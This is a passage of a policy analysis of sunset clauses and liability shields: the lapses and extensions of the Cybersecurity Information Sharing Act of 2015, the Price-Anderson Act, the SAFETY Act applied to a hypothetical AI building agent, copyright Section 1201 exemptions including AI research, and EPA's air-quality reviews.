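Unlike Ohio's data-breach defense, the related federal shield, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, has a sunset clause. The Act protects companies that warn each other and the government about cyberattacks, and Congress set it to expire after ten years. It expired in September 2025, before Congress had agreed on a long-term renewal. Congress has since extended it three times, for at most eight months each time, and it will expire again on December 11, 2026 unless Congress acts.

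### What the Act protects

Suppose a bank finds that hackers are using a fake login page to steal passwords. It could warn other banks by sending them the page's address and a description of the attack. But its lawyers may worry that a customer will sue over data in the warning, that sharing information with competitors will look like collusion, or that a regulator will use the warning against the bank.

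The Act addresses each of these worries. It protects private companies from liability for monitoring computer systems and sharing threat information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). It also exempts this sharing from antitrust law and exempts the shared information from public-records requests. The law firm DWT's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) also lists limits on using the information for regulation and enforcement.

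The liability protection is an immunity, so if a customer sues the bank over a warning it shared under the Act, the court must promptly dismiss the suit. To qualify, the bank must share the information for a cybersecurity purpose, remove personal details it knows are unrelated to the threat, and keep the data secure. But its own security program does not have to meet any published standard.

The Act's definitions determine which threats a company can safely report, and they can become outdated even though the Act does not rely on any edition of an outside standard.

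### Two lapses and three extensions

| Period | In force? | Length |
|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2025 | Yes | Almost ten years |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | No | Six weeks |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | Yes | 11 weeks |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | No | Three days |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | Yes | Eight months |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | Yes | Ten weeks |

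The dates of the lapses come from Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which cites guidance from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency, which has the same initials as the Act, helps run the sharing program.

Congress put all three extensions in bills that fund the government. The shield therefore depended on budget disputes unrelated to cybersecurity, and both lapses coincided with government shutdowns. Supporters had hoped to renew the shield through the annual defense bill instead, but the compromise version, negotiated after the first extension and before the second, left the renewal out, according to the law firm Akin's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*.

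### Warnings sent before and during a gap

The Act has a one-sentence savings clause, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §1510* (2026). Under it, the Act's provisions "shall continue in effect" for any authorized action taken before the Act expired and for information obtained through such an action. If the bank sent its warning on September 15, 2025 and a customer sued in October, the bank kept its immunity.

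The savings clause does not cover a warning the bank sent on October 15, during the first lapse, because the Act had already expired. The bank is protected only if a later extension applied retroactively to that period.

The wording suggests that the extensions were retroactive. The Act is effective for a single period starting on December 18, 2015, and the extensions moved the end of that period. Read literally, the period now includes both lapses.

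The first stopgap law, Congress' *H. R. 5371* (2025), also provides that the time it covers "shall be considered to have begun on October 1, 2025". Despite this rule, the section extending a charge on people convicted of certain crimes "shall not apply retroactively". Congress would hardly have needed that exception if all the law's extensions took effect only in November. For the second lapse, the Senate amendment in Bill Sponsor's *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026) treats the period from about January 31 as covered by the earlier stopgap.

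Lawyers have described the outcome differently. Brown (2026), in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the February renewal retroactive to the original expiry date. DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) describes the Act only as having lapsed twice. One Senate bill would have made the protections expressly retroactive, which suggests its drafters did not want to leave the question to a judge.

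A court would probably protect the bank's October warning, but the bank could not have known that when it had to decide whether to send it. Retroactive protection helps companies that took the risk of sharing during a gap, but it comes too late to persuade more cautious companies to send the warnings they withheld.

### The Senate standoff

Members of both parties and senior cyber officials in the Trump administration support the Act. The main obstacle to a long-term renewal is Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee.

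Paul wants the renewal to include an amendment barring federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to the cybersecurity agency's past work on disinformation, which included efforts to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work restricted free speech and said the work had ended anyway (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

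The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has accused Paul of conflating the Act with the agency, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Peters has introduced two bills that would extend the Act through fiscal 2035, one of them without other changes. He told Roll Call that Paul "continues to be the impediment", and Paul said he has offered his amendment for more than two years.

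The sunset clause gives Paul much of his leverage. Because the Act expires, he can demand his amendment as a condition of a long renewal, whereas if the Act were permanent, he would have to persuade Congress to pass the amendment. The short extensions weaken that leverage by keeping the Act in force without meeting his demand, so neither side has had to give way.

Industry groups have campaigned for renewal throughout. In May 2025, a coalition of 52 organizations urged Congress to act before the first deadline. On November 1, 2026, another 35 groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, asked for a ten-year extension in the new defense bill. They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed, so defenders must share information faster.

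In July the House passed its version of the defense bill, which would extend the Act through 2035, but the Senate's version has no extension. A House draft of a federal AI law would also extend the Act through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

### New dates, old definitions

The first two extensions changed only the Act's end date. The November 2025 law required the Act to be applied as if it contained a later date. The February 2026 law replaced "September 30, 2025" with "September 30, 2026" in the text, as LegisLetter's *H.R. 7148* (2026) shows. The third extension moved the end date to December 11, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, was still warning in November that AI-specific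 threats are hard to report because the Act predates generative AI.

The definitions have other gaps besides AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that they do not explicitly cover the industrial equipment that controls pipelines and dams, or edge devices such as home routers, although hackers have attacked both. A company that finds a new attack on a dam's control system may therefore have to ask its lawyers whether the Act protects a warning about it.

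Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that the Act's existing definitions could arguably cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but that it would benefit from new definitions for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy of it.

In 2025 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would renew the Act through 2035 with selected revisions, but the bill has not reached a floor vote. Extending the Act by changing a date in a funding bill was much easier. A ten-year renewal without other changes would give companies the certainty they want, but it would also delay the next deadline for updating the definitions until 2035. Daniel has suggested a medium-term renewal of the current text to give lawmakers time to revise it.

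### Whether companies stopped sharing

Before the first lapse, Daniel predicted "a considerable blow to cybersecurity efforts" in *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* (2025). As late as May 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse" if the Act expired. Both predictions concerned a permanent expiry more than a gap of a few weeks.

Reports from the lapses describe a smaller effect. Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) says sharing continued while companies reassessed their legal risks. In MeriTalk's *Shutdown Leaves Cyber Info Sharing in Legal Limbo, Experts Warn*, a former official of the cybersecurity agency expected no immediate disruption but said companies with new threat information would have to consult their lawyers before sharing it. That delay could matter if an attack spreads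 within hours. The federal government could still issue alerts under its other legal powers.

The *CISO Survival Guide* (2025) from GuidePoint Security, which sells security services, gave a more negative account. In it, many people reported that some information flows had slowed or stopped, but the firm did not quantify the decline.

Daniel's later comments are more telling because they go against his own forecast. In October 2026 he told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share, which would be hard to notice among companies already in his alliance.

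There seem to be no published figures comparing how much companies shared before, during and after the lapses. Total traffic on the government's automated sharing system could stay steady even if companies sent less, because the system mainly distributes information from government agencies. Staff and budget cuts, which Daniel said had led the cybersecurity agency to issue fewer alerts, would also complicate the comparison.

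The lapses were short, and companies may have expected Congress to renew the Act retroactively. We can therefore learn little from their behavior during the lapses about what they would do if the Act expired for good.

### The case for and against expiry dates

Congress often puts sunset clauses in surveillance and cybersecurity laws, and legal scholars disagree about whether they help. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen argued that they are most useful when lawmakers face a new and poorly understood problem. Congress can pass a law, watch how it works and decide again with better information. An expiry date also gives Congress more control over the agencies that carry out the law, because those agencies need its approval to continue.

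The 2015 Act partly supports this argument. Privacy was a main concern when Congress passed it, but recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that the program had helped information sharing (Bright Defense, *CISA 2015 Faces September 30 Expiration*, 2026). Congress therefore had the kind of evidence Gersen wanted it to have, on both the Act's benefits and its outdated definitions, but did not use it in any of the three extensions.

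Rebecca Kysar is more skeptical. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), on tax law, she argued that expiring provisions let politicians repeatedly demand support from interest groups, which must keep lobbying for the same benefit. In *Lasting Legislation* (2011), she challenged the broader enthusiasm for temporary laws. The repeated industry letters fit her account, as does Brown's advice that companies lobby for renewal directly or through trade associations and law firms. But Paul is asking for a policy change, and there is no sign that he is using the deadline to raise money. His position is better evidence that a sunset clause can give one legislator bargaining power over an unrelated issue.

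Sofia Ranchordás, who writes about sunset clauses and experimental regulation, thinks a temporary law can suit a fast-changing technology and still be predictable if lawmakers set the end date in advance and evaluate the results before deciding what comes next. This would address the common objection that temporary laws make it hard for companies to plan. The original ten-year term roughly met those conditions, but the stopgaps did not, because a company can't plan a sharing program around a deadline ten weeks away and no evaluation could produce much new evidence in that time.

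Sunset clauses have sometimes led to reform. The National Security Agency had used one section of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that section expired in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed the program, Congress restored it within days but banned bulk collection. Congress let the section lapse again in 2020 and did not renew it, although a savings clause kept the old powers for investigations already under way.

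The main difference may be what the opponents wanted. Critics of the phone program wanted to change the expiring power, so the deadline led to a negotiation over it. Paul's main demand, by contrast, would leave the threat-sharing rules as they are, so the Act's definitions might not change even if he and Peters reached a deal.

### The nuclear liability cap

Congress has also repeatedly renewed the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 nuclear liability cap. Unlike the threat-sharing extensions, most of its major renewals changed the terms.

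| Renewed | New end date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1977 | Government coverage shrinks as private insurance grows |
| 1975 | 1987 | After a major accident, each reactor's owner pays up to $5 million into a shared fund |
| 1988 | 2002 | Payment rises to as much as $63 million per reactor, adjusted for inflation |
| 2005 | 2025 | Payment rises to as much as $95.8 million per reactor |
| 2024 | 2065 | Higher limit for some accidents abroad involving government contractors |

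Price-Anderson's expiry date applies only to new licenses, so reactors licensed earlier keep their coverage. When Congress missed the 1987 deadline, it could spend a year negotiating much larger payments without disrupting existing plants. A lapse in the 2015 Act, by contrast, affects every company that wants to send a warning from the next day on, so Congress is under pressure to pass the quickest extension it can.

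The 2024 renewal doubled the previous term to 40 years and left the domestic system largely unchanged. Investors in a reactor that may run for 60 years or more have good reason to want a long term. Congress can still amend the law at any time, and inflation adjustments will keep raising the payments. But the next deadline is so far away that the sunset clause now does little to force a review. If a new reactor design in the 2030s made accidents much more or less costly, lawmakers would have to reopen the liability cap on their own initiative.

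### A savings clause for an AI product

A bank sends a warning on a particular day, so a court can easily tell whether it acted before the Act expired. The timing is harder to determine with an AI product. Suppose Larkfield's shield had expired after the company sold its building-control agent but before the agent injured Ana Ortiz. Larkfield would point to its testing and the sale if a savings clause protected any "action" taken before expiry. Ortiz would reply that Larkfield was still running the agent on the day of the accident and could have updated it.

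A legislature could avoid this dispute by stating whether protection depends on the date of sale or the date of the accident. With the date of sale, Larkfield knows when it sells the agent whether it is protected, but the shield may cover an outdated version for as long as customers use it. Using the date of the accident ends protection for old practices when the shield expires, but Larkfield could lose its defense for products it has already sold. The accident date is easier to justify for software that the company can update remotely than for a machine it would have to recall.

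## Anti-terrorism products protected one by one for a fixed term

Under the SAFETY Act of 2002 (Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies), protection expires product by product, whereas every company lost its shield on the same day when the threat-sharing Act lapsed. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reviews individual security products and services. For those it approves, it limits lawsuits against the sellers over terrorist attacks. Each approval expires after five to eight years unless DHS renews it, which does not require a vote in Congress.

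Congress passed the Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when insurers were still working out how to price terrorism. If a bomb detector missed a bomb, its maker could face claims from thousands of people and might not be able to buy enough insurance to cover them. Congress worried that companies would keep useful products off the market. The Act also covers software, and services such as security at a concert.

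### Three levels of protection

The Department of Homeland Security set out the levels in 6 CFR Part 25, published as *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006).

| Level | Term | Effect on a victim's claim | Attacks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing designation | Usually no more than 36 months | Same limits as a full designation | Only those during the term |
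| Designation | Five to eight years | Caps total damages at the insurance DHS requires; bars punitive damages | Later attacks too, for units sold during the term |
| Certification | Same as the product's designation | Adds a presumption that the seller has a defense to the claim | Later attacks too, for units sold during the term |

Suppose DHS requires the detector's maker to carry $50 million of insurance, and an attack causes losses of $400 million for which the maker would otherwise be liable. With a designation, the victims can recover at most $50 million in total. They have to sue in federal court, and under DHS's reading of the Act they can sue only the seller, not the airport that bought the detector. Any insurance or government benefits they receive reduce what the seller owes them.

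If the detector is certified, victims may recover nothing from the seller, because certification creates a rebuttable presumption that the "government contractor defense" applies. Courts developed this defense for companies that build equipment to the government's specifications, but the Act extends it to sellers that designed their own products and never sold them to the government. Victims can overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the seller deliberately deceived DHS during its review. Proving that the detector was badly designed or out of date is not enough, so certification protects the seller from most victims' claims much as immunity would.

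DHS also reads the Act as adopting the government contractor defense as it stood in 2002, without later court decisions, which in effect makes the Act's reference to case law static. DHS reasoned that Congress wanted to give sellers certainty.

### From application to expiry

A seller sends DHS a description of the product, evidence that it works and details of the seller's insurance. DHS has 30 days to check that the application is complete, then 90 days to approve it, refuse it or ask for more information. It can extend the 90 days by up to 45 without giving a reason. These periods total 165 days. Sellers have no right to appeal a refusal.

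DHS considers the product's effectiveness, any previous government use, the seller's potential liability and whether the seller would withhold the product without protection. A product does not have to meet every criterion. The U.S. Code (2023) also lists the evaluation of all scientific studies "that can be feasibly conducted", but DHS may consider how urgently the product is needed when deciding whether to wait for more studies.

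The evidence can come from an independent laboratory, field use or the seller's own tests. DHS may also consider whether a product is substantially equivalent to one it has already approved, so a new detector can qualify partly on an older detector's record. For certification, the seller must also supply safety and hazard analyses, and DHS must review the design and conclude that the product will perform as intended and is safe to use.

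DHS then sets how much insurance the seller must carry. It can't demand more than insurers are willing to sell, or so much that the premiums would unreasonably distort the product's price. If the seller lets its insurance lapse, victims still can't recover more than the required amount, but the seller must pay any damages itself. DHS can end the designation if the seller fails to certify that it is insured.

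Three commenters on the draft rules wanted designations to last at least ten years or never expire. DHS refused because threats and the insurance market change, and a product that works against today's attacks may not work against later ones. A seller can apply for renewal during the last two years of the term.

Expiry affects only new sales. For units already sold, the limits on liability continue "in perpetuity". If an airport buys a detector in the last week of an eight-year term and uses it for 15 years, the seller stays protected throughout, and by the end the evidence behind the approval will be more than 23 years old. Under a developmental testing designation, by contrast, the protection covers only attacks that happen during the term, and DHS can withdraw it at any time.

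### When the seller changes the product

DHS's first rules, issued in 2003, were much stricter about changes. A product automatically lost its protection if the seller made a "significant modification", meaning one that could significantly reduce the product's safety or effectiveness, unless DHS had approved it.

Sellers objected that after an attack, victims' lawyers could search the product's history for a change and argue that it had ended the protection years earlier. This was a particular problem for services, because security companies adapt their work to each site. Critics also argued that Congress had named only one way to defeat the presumption that comes with certification, fraud or willful misconduct in the application, so DHS could not add another by regulation.

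DHS removed the automatic loss of protection in 2006. A seller can now make routine changes without telling DHS, as long as the product still fits the description in its approval. If a change takes the product outside that description, the seller must notify DHS, and the change is approved if DHS does not respond within 60 days. DHS can accept the change, ask for more information or order the seller to make the product fit the description again. If the seller doesn't comply, DHS can announce publicly that the approval does not apply to the modified product.

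If DHS does not renew an approval, protection for new sales ends, but if it does not answer a notice of modification, protection extends to the modified product, which DHS may never have examined. Extending protection by default is risky when the agency has a backlog, because more changes pass without review as its staff get busier.

### Approvals and the Las Vegas lawsuits

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) approved only six technologies in the program's first 16 months, from October 2003 to February 2005. It then changed its procedures and approved another 68 in 14 months. The program is still running, and DHS's *SAFETY Act Metrics* page now tracks average review times and applications under evaluation for more than 120 days, the time limit in the rules, or 165 days, the limit with the extension.

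Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015) reported that no court had yet applied the protections. The first major attempt to use them followed the October 1, 2017, shooting in Las Vegas, when a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel fired on a concert, killing 58 people and injuring more than 850.

Some of the victims sued the hotel's owner, MGM, for failing to notice that a guest was stockpiling guns. They withdrew those suits, apparently to refile them with other victims. In July 2018 MGM sued the victims, asking federal judges to declare it not liable. Its suits named more than 800 people in California and more than 200 in Nevada, according to MPR News' *MGM files lawsuits denying liability over Las Vegas shooting* (2018).

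The SAFETY Act certification that MGM relied on belonged to Contemporary Services Corporation, the security company it had hired to guard the concert. According to *The Route 91 Harvest Festival Shooting* (Smart, 2019), MGM claimed that the victims' injuries involved security at the concert, that the Act therefore governed their claims, and that they could sue only the seller of the security service. As a certified seller, the company could have claimed the government contractor defense, which might have left the victims with nobody they could sue successfully.

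DHS's rules supported part of this argument because they bar suits against a product's buyers. They also define terrorism broadly, as an unlawful act that causes harm in the United States and uses weapons or other methods intended to cause mass injury or loss, whether or not the motive is political. But the Secretary of Homeland Security has to determine that an attack qualifies, and had not done so for Las Vegas. The law firm Venable (2018) noted that no mass shooting had ever received that designation.

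Smart objected that many of the victims' claims concerned what hotel staff did or failed to do in the days before the attack, not the approved service. DHS had never reviewed the hotel's own security. Brian Finch, a lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting victims*, also thought MGM was applying the Act too broadly.

MGM settled with the victims in 2019 for up to $800 million, and no court seems to have decided whether the Act applied. The dispute shows how a liability shield for one company's service could extend to its customers. An AI law that copied the SAFETY Act would need to specify whether a hospital or landlord using an approved product is also protected, and for which of its own mistakes.

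### An AI agent that changes every two months

Suppose a state sets up a similar program for AI products, covering ordinary accidents instead of terrorism, and approves Larkfield's building agent in January 2027. The approval describes an agent that controls boilers and ventilation, runs on a named AI model and asks a person before shutting anything off. Larkfield then changes the agent every two months.

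| Month | Change | Does Larkfield have to notify the agency? |
|---|---|---|
| March | Corrects an error in temperature readings | No, this is routine |
| May | Adds a filter for commands hidden in documents | No, the agent still fits the description |
| July | Switches to a newer AI model | Yes, the approval names the old one |
| September | Lets the agent control gas valves | Yes, this is a new function |
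| November | Lets the agent shut off ventilation without asking | Yes, this removes a safeguard in the description |

The May change shows an advantage of this approval over a static reference to a standard. Larkfield can improve its agent without risking its protection because the approval describes the product rather than a fixed list of tests.

How the July change is treated depends on the approval's wording. If the approval said only that the agent runs on "an AI model", Larkfield could switch models without telling anyone, so it would have good reason to ask for that vaguer wording. The agent would still fit its description, but it might respond differently to the same email, and the agency's original evidence would be of little use in judging it.

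For a notice sent on July 1, DHS's 60-day limit would give the agency until August 30 to respond, two days before the next change. That is very little time to test a new model. If the agency asked for more information, the 60-day count would pause and the reviews would start to overlap.

The backlog would be worse if the agency required a full review of every version. At DHS's maximum of 165 days, it would decide on the March version in mid-August, six weeks after Larkfield started selling the July version. The decision on the July version would come in mid-December, after two more changes. Larkfield would usually have two or three versions under review at once, even if the agency met every deadline.

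Ten companies releasing versions at this pace would file 60 applications a year. DHS approved about 58 technologies a year across the whole program after it sped up its reviews, so ten AI companies could create roughly as much work as all of those approvals. Ball (2025) proposes leaving certification to private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees, which would move much of this work out of the agency.

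DHS can also issue a block designation, which covers a whole category of products that meet established performance standards. Later applicants in that category don't have to prove the technology's merits again. Block designations would save an AI agency a lot of work, but they would bring back the problem of aging standards, since they also last five to eight years.

### Expiry without a vote

The program's main strength is that protection for new sales ends by default. A single senator cannot hold up renewal for every company, the way one did with the threat-sharing Act, and the agency can refuse to renew protection for one outdated product without affecting the others. The agency also examines the product itself, so a state shield built the same way would resemble Michigan's old protection for FDA-approved drugs and be easier to defend in court than one tied to NIST's framework.

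But five to eight years is a long time in AI. Suppose researchers discover a new way to hijack building agents in February 2027, a month after Larkfield's approval. DHS's rules require sellers to report certain changes to their products, but not new evidence that an unchanged product is unsafe. With an eight-year term, Larkfield could keep selling the vulnerable agent under its shield until January 2035, an update lag of almost eight years. Agents sold before then would stay protected permanently.

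The agency might also be reluctant to refuse products, because a program that few companies join looks like a failure. In 2006, DHS cited a more than tenfold increase in approvals as a sign of improvement. DHS acknowledged that the program might bring more products to market but lower their average effectiveness, and tentatively concluded that the public would still benefit. That may be right for bomb detectors that companies would not otherwise sell, but the argument is weaker for AI products that companies already sell without a shield.

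Outsiders would have trouble checking DHS's judgment because it keeps applications confidential, including the fact that a company has applied. The NRC, by contrast, reviews new inspection codes in public. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps attackers from learning a product's weaknesses, but it also makes it harder for victims to find evidence that a seller deceived DHS, which is the only evidence that can defeat a certification.

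DHS's developmental testing designation would suit AI better than its full designation. An agency could approve Larkfield's agent for a year in a limited number of buildings, cover only accidents during that year, and withdraw protection if researchers found a serious flaw. Larkfield would have a reason to update the agents it had already sold. But it would be less certain of protection, and might decide that a shield the agency could withdraw at any time was not worth the cost of applying.

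## Copyright exemptions and air quality limits reviewed every few years

SAFETY Act approvals expire on different dates for different products. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act bans breaking digital locks, and its temporary exemptions all expire together every three years unless officials grant them again. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its national air quality limits every five years, a duty OSHA does not have for its workplace limits. But if EPA misses a review, the old limit stays in force.

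Copyright officials have nearly always finished on time, while EPA has usually been late, often by several years.

### One copyright cycle

Congress banned breaking digital locks in 1998. A digital lock is any technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc or the access controls on a tractor's software. Breaking one can be illegal even for a purpose that copyright law otherwise allows, such as repairing one's own machine. Congress therefore wrote some permanent exceptions and let the Librarian of Congress add temporary ones.

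A temporary exemption shields particular users from liability when they break a digital lock for particular purposes. It covers only breaking the lock, because the Librarian of Congress has no power to exempt the sale of tools for doing so.

The most recent complete cycle took almost 17 months, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024).

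1. **Petitions.** The Copyright Office asked for petitions in June 2023. It received 38 to renew existing exemptions and 11 for new or broader ones, which it grouped into seven classes.
2. **Evidence and opposition.** In October it published the list of exemptions it expected to renew. Supporters and opponents of the seven new classes then filed about 50 submissions, and 41 people from 19 groups spoke at hearings in April 2024.
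3. **Recommendation.** The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, consulted NTIA and sent her recommendation to the Librarian in October.
4. **Rule.** The Librarian accepted all of it and issued the rule on October 28, 2024.

Petitioners for a new exemption must prove that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses over the next three years. For example, two groups asked for an exemption to repair all commercial and industrial equipment and offered four kinds as representative. The Register thought they had proved their case only for food preparation equipment in shops and restaurants. In all, the Librarian granted three of the seven classes at least in part.

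### Why renewal needed a shortcut

Until 2018, supporters of an existing exemption had to prove their case from the beginning in every cycle, even if nobody objected. If their new evidence fell short, the exemption ended. In 2012 the Librarian declined to renew an exemption that let people unlock newly bought phones for use on another network. More than 100,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and Congress restored the exemption by statute in 2014.

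After a 2017 policy study, the Copyright Office concluded that it could rely on evidence from earlier cycles if that evidence was still sound. Supporters of an exemption now fill in a short form, described in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), and explain in a paragraph or two why people still need the exemption. One of them also signs a declaration, based on personal knowledge, that the facts and law behind it have not materially changed.

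The office then recommends renewal unless it receives "meaningful opposition", which means evidence that the old record is no longer reliable. A new court ruling, technology or business model could qualify, but speculation does not. If the opposition is meaningful, supporters have to make a full case again, as they would for a new exemption.

The shortcut saves a lot of work, but it can also make renewal a formality. In 2018 and 2021, petitioners defended an exemption for multimedia e-books by pointing to one professor's continuing series, but gave few details of any progress. The office renewed the exemption anyway and suggested that they provide more information next time.

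An exemption still ends if nobody petitions to renew it. In 2021 the Librarian of Congress allowed players with physical disabilities to break locks on video games to use alternative controllers. The Register of Copyrights thought the case was strong enough for Congress to make the exemption permanent. Nobody petitioned to renew it in 2023, so the Register could not recommend renewal, and it ended in 2024. It was the only exemption from the previous cycle to lapse.

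The Register has since told Congress that it is time to consider making some exemptions permanent, including one for repairing farm machinery, according to ARL's *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*. Permanent exemptions would spare users from seeking renewal every three years, but would also remove the regular opportunity to challenge an exemption that no longer makes sense.

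### How the security research exemption grew

The Librarian allowed security testing of copy-protected CDs in 2006 and of video games in 2010. In 2015 the Librarian granted a much broader exemption for good-faith security research, and later changed its terms twice.

| Rule | What researchers could examine | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles and some medical devices | A one-year wait, except for voting machines; a controlled setting; no violation of any other law |
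| 2018 | Any lawfully acquired device, or a computer system if its owner or operator agrees | No wait; a setting designed to avoid harm |
| 2021 | The same | Breaking another law no longer cancels the exemption, though researchers can still be liable under that law |
| 2024 | The same | The same |

Because of the one-year wait, researchers could use most of the 2015 exemption for only two of its three years. Under the old condition about other laws, a researcher who broke an unrelated rule while testing a car could also lose the copyright exemption.

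The three-year cycle gave researchers regular chances to argue that such conditions were unnecessary. But the improvements came from full reviews, because a petitioner cannot use the streamlined process to change an exemption's wording. In 2024 nobody opposed renewal, and the exemption continued unchanged. *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, by the computer scientists Blaze and Bellovin, requests another renewal in the current cycle.

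### The 2024 decision on AI research

In the 2024 cycle, researchers also asked for an exemption to study whether generative AI systems are trustworthy. They wanted to test for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output, and feared that getting around account checks and other safeguards on AI companies' websites would break the ban. The security exemption fit this work poorly, because a biased answer is not necessarily a security flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that existing legal protections generally do not cover non-security flaws.

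Opponents argued that the proposed wording was broad enough to cover Blu-ray players, and that the researchers had not explained which locks they needed to break. They also thought it was too early to make rules for such a new technology. NTIA supported an exemption. It doubted that the ban applied to most of the research, but thought some prompts might count as breaking a lock. It also believed researchers who said fear of the ban had held back their work.

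The Register recommended refusing the exemption. She thought the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption would not solve them. If a company suspends a researcher's account, for example, a copyright exemption does not restore it. She agreed that the research was important but suggested that Congress or other agencies were better placed to act.

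The refusal still helped researchers, because the office stated that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201 (Alger, 2024, *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*). But this only clarifies copyright law. AI companies can still enforce their terms of service against researchers, and hacking laws still apply.

### The cycle that ends in 2027

The next cycle began in June 2026 and drew 43 renewal petitions. The Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*.

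Manufacturers had opposed that exemption in 2024 as well, arguing mainly that it undermined federal safety standards for medical equipment and that a recent Supreme Court decision had changed the law on fair use. The Register rejected both arguments. This time they brought new evidence, which Gayed (2026) describes in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investment newsletter. The trade association AdvaMed filed sworn declarations from device executives. It argued that the software for servicing a machine is a separate work from the software that runs it on patients, with different locks and separate licenses.

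The office decided that this might make the old record unreliable. Repair companies therefore have to make the full case for the exemption again, with their first submissions due on December 7, 2026. If they fail, it will expire in October 2027. Eight weeks before the office's decision, a federal appeals court had upheld the dismissal of the manufacturers' lawsuit against the same exemption, but they still contested its renewal.

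The office plans to renew the security research exemption without changes. It also plans to renew two exemptions that let researchers at nonprofit universities break locks to analyze large collections of books and films. Publishers were worried about AI, and the office confirmed that these researchers may break locks to build training data for AI models. Renewing an exemption unchanged can protect a use that was much less common when officials first approved it.

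### Air quality limits that outlast their deadlines

In 1977 Congress required EPA to complete a thorough review of its national air quality limits by the end of 1980, and every five years after that. An independent scientific committee advises EPA, which must revise a limit if the evidence justifies a change. The limits must protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that EPA cannot consider cost when setting them.

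EPA's decisions on ozone and airborne particles show how the schedule has worked. The ozone limits are in parts per million (ppm) and the particle limits in micrograms per cubic meter (µg/m³).

| Pollutant | Decision | Result | Years since the last decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1979 | Raised from 0.08 to 0.12 ppm over one hour | – |
| | 1993 | Kept | 14 |
| | 1997 | Changed to 0.08 ppm over eight hours | 4 |
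| | 2008 | Lowered to 0.075 ppm | 11 |
| | 2015 | Lowered to 0.070 ppm | 7½ |
| | 2020 | Kept | 5 |
| Particles | 1971 | First limits, for total dust | – |
| | 1987 | New limits for particles small enough to inhale deeply | 16 |
| | 1997 | Annual limit of 15 µg/m³ added for fine particles | 10 |
| | 2006 | Daily limit for fine particles cut from 65 to 35 µg/m³ | 9 |
| | 2012 | Annual limit cut to 12 µg/m³ | 6 |
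| | 2020 | Kept | 8 |
| | 2024 | Annual limit cut to 9 µg/m³ | 3 |

Only two of the eleven intervals were shorter than five years, although EPA missed the 2020 deadline for ozone by less than three months. EPA set a limit for lead in 1978 and made no formal decision on it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90%.

The delays matter because the limits affect many people. EPA estimated that its 2024 limit for fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032, at a cost of about $590 million that year.

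### How lawsuits force a decision

The Clean Air Act allows anyone to sue EPA for failing to carry out a mandatory duty, such as the five-year review. An environmental group or a state first gives EPA 60 days' notice and, if EPA still does not act, asks a federal court to set a deadline. EPA can seldom deny that it is late, so the dispute is usually about how much more time it needs. Often the two sides agree on a date and the judge makes it binding.

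EPA's review of the ozone limit was due in March 2013. Health and environmental groups sued that June, and in April 2014 a judge ordered EPA to decide by October 1, 2015. EPA lowered the limit that day, two years and seven months late. Court orders or settlements set the dates for at least six of the eleven decisions in the table. The 2008 decision on lead also followed a lawsuit, by a Missouri environmental group.

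A court can require EPA to decide formally whether to revise its limits, but the agency chooses the outcome. A federal appeals court held this in 1989 in a case about sulfur dioxide. Opponents can challenge the outcome in a separate suit, which takes more time.

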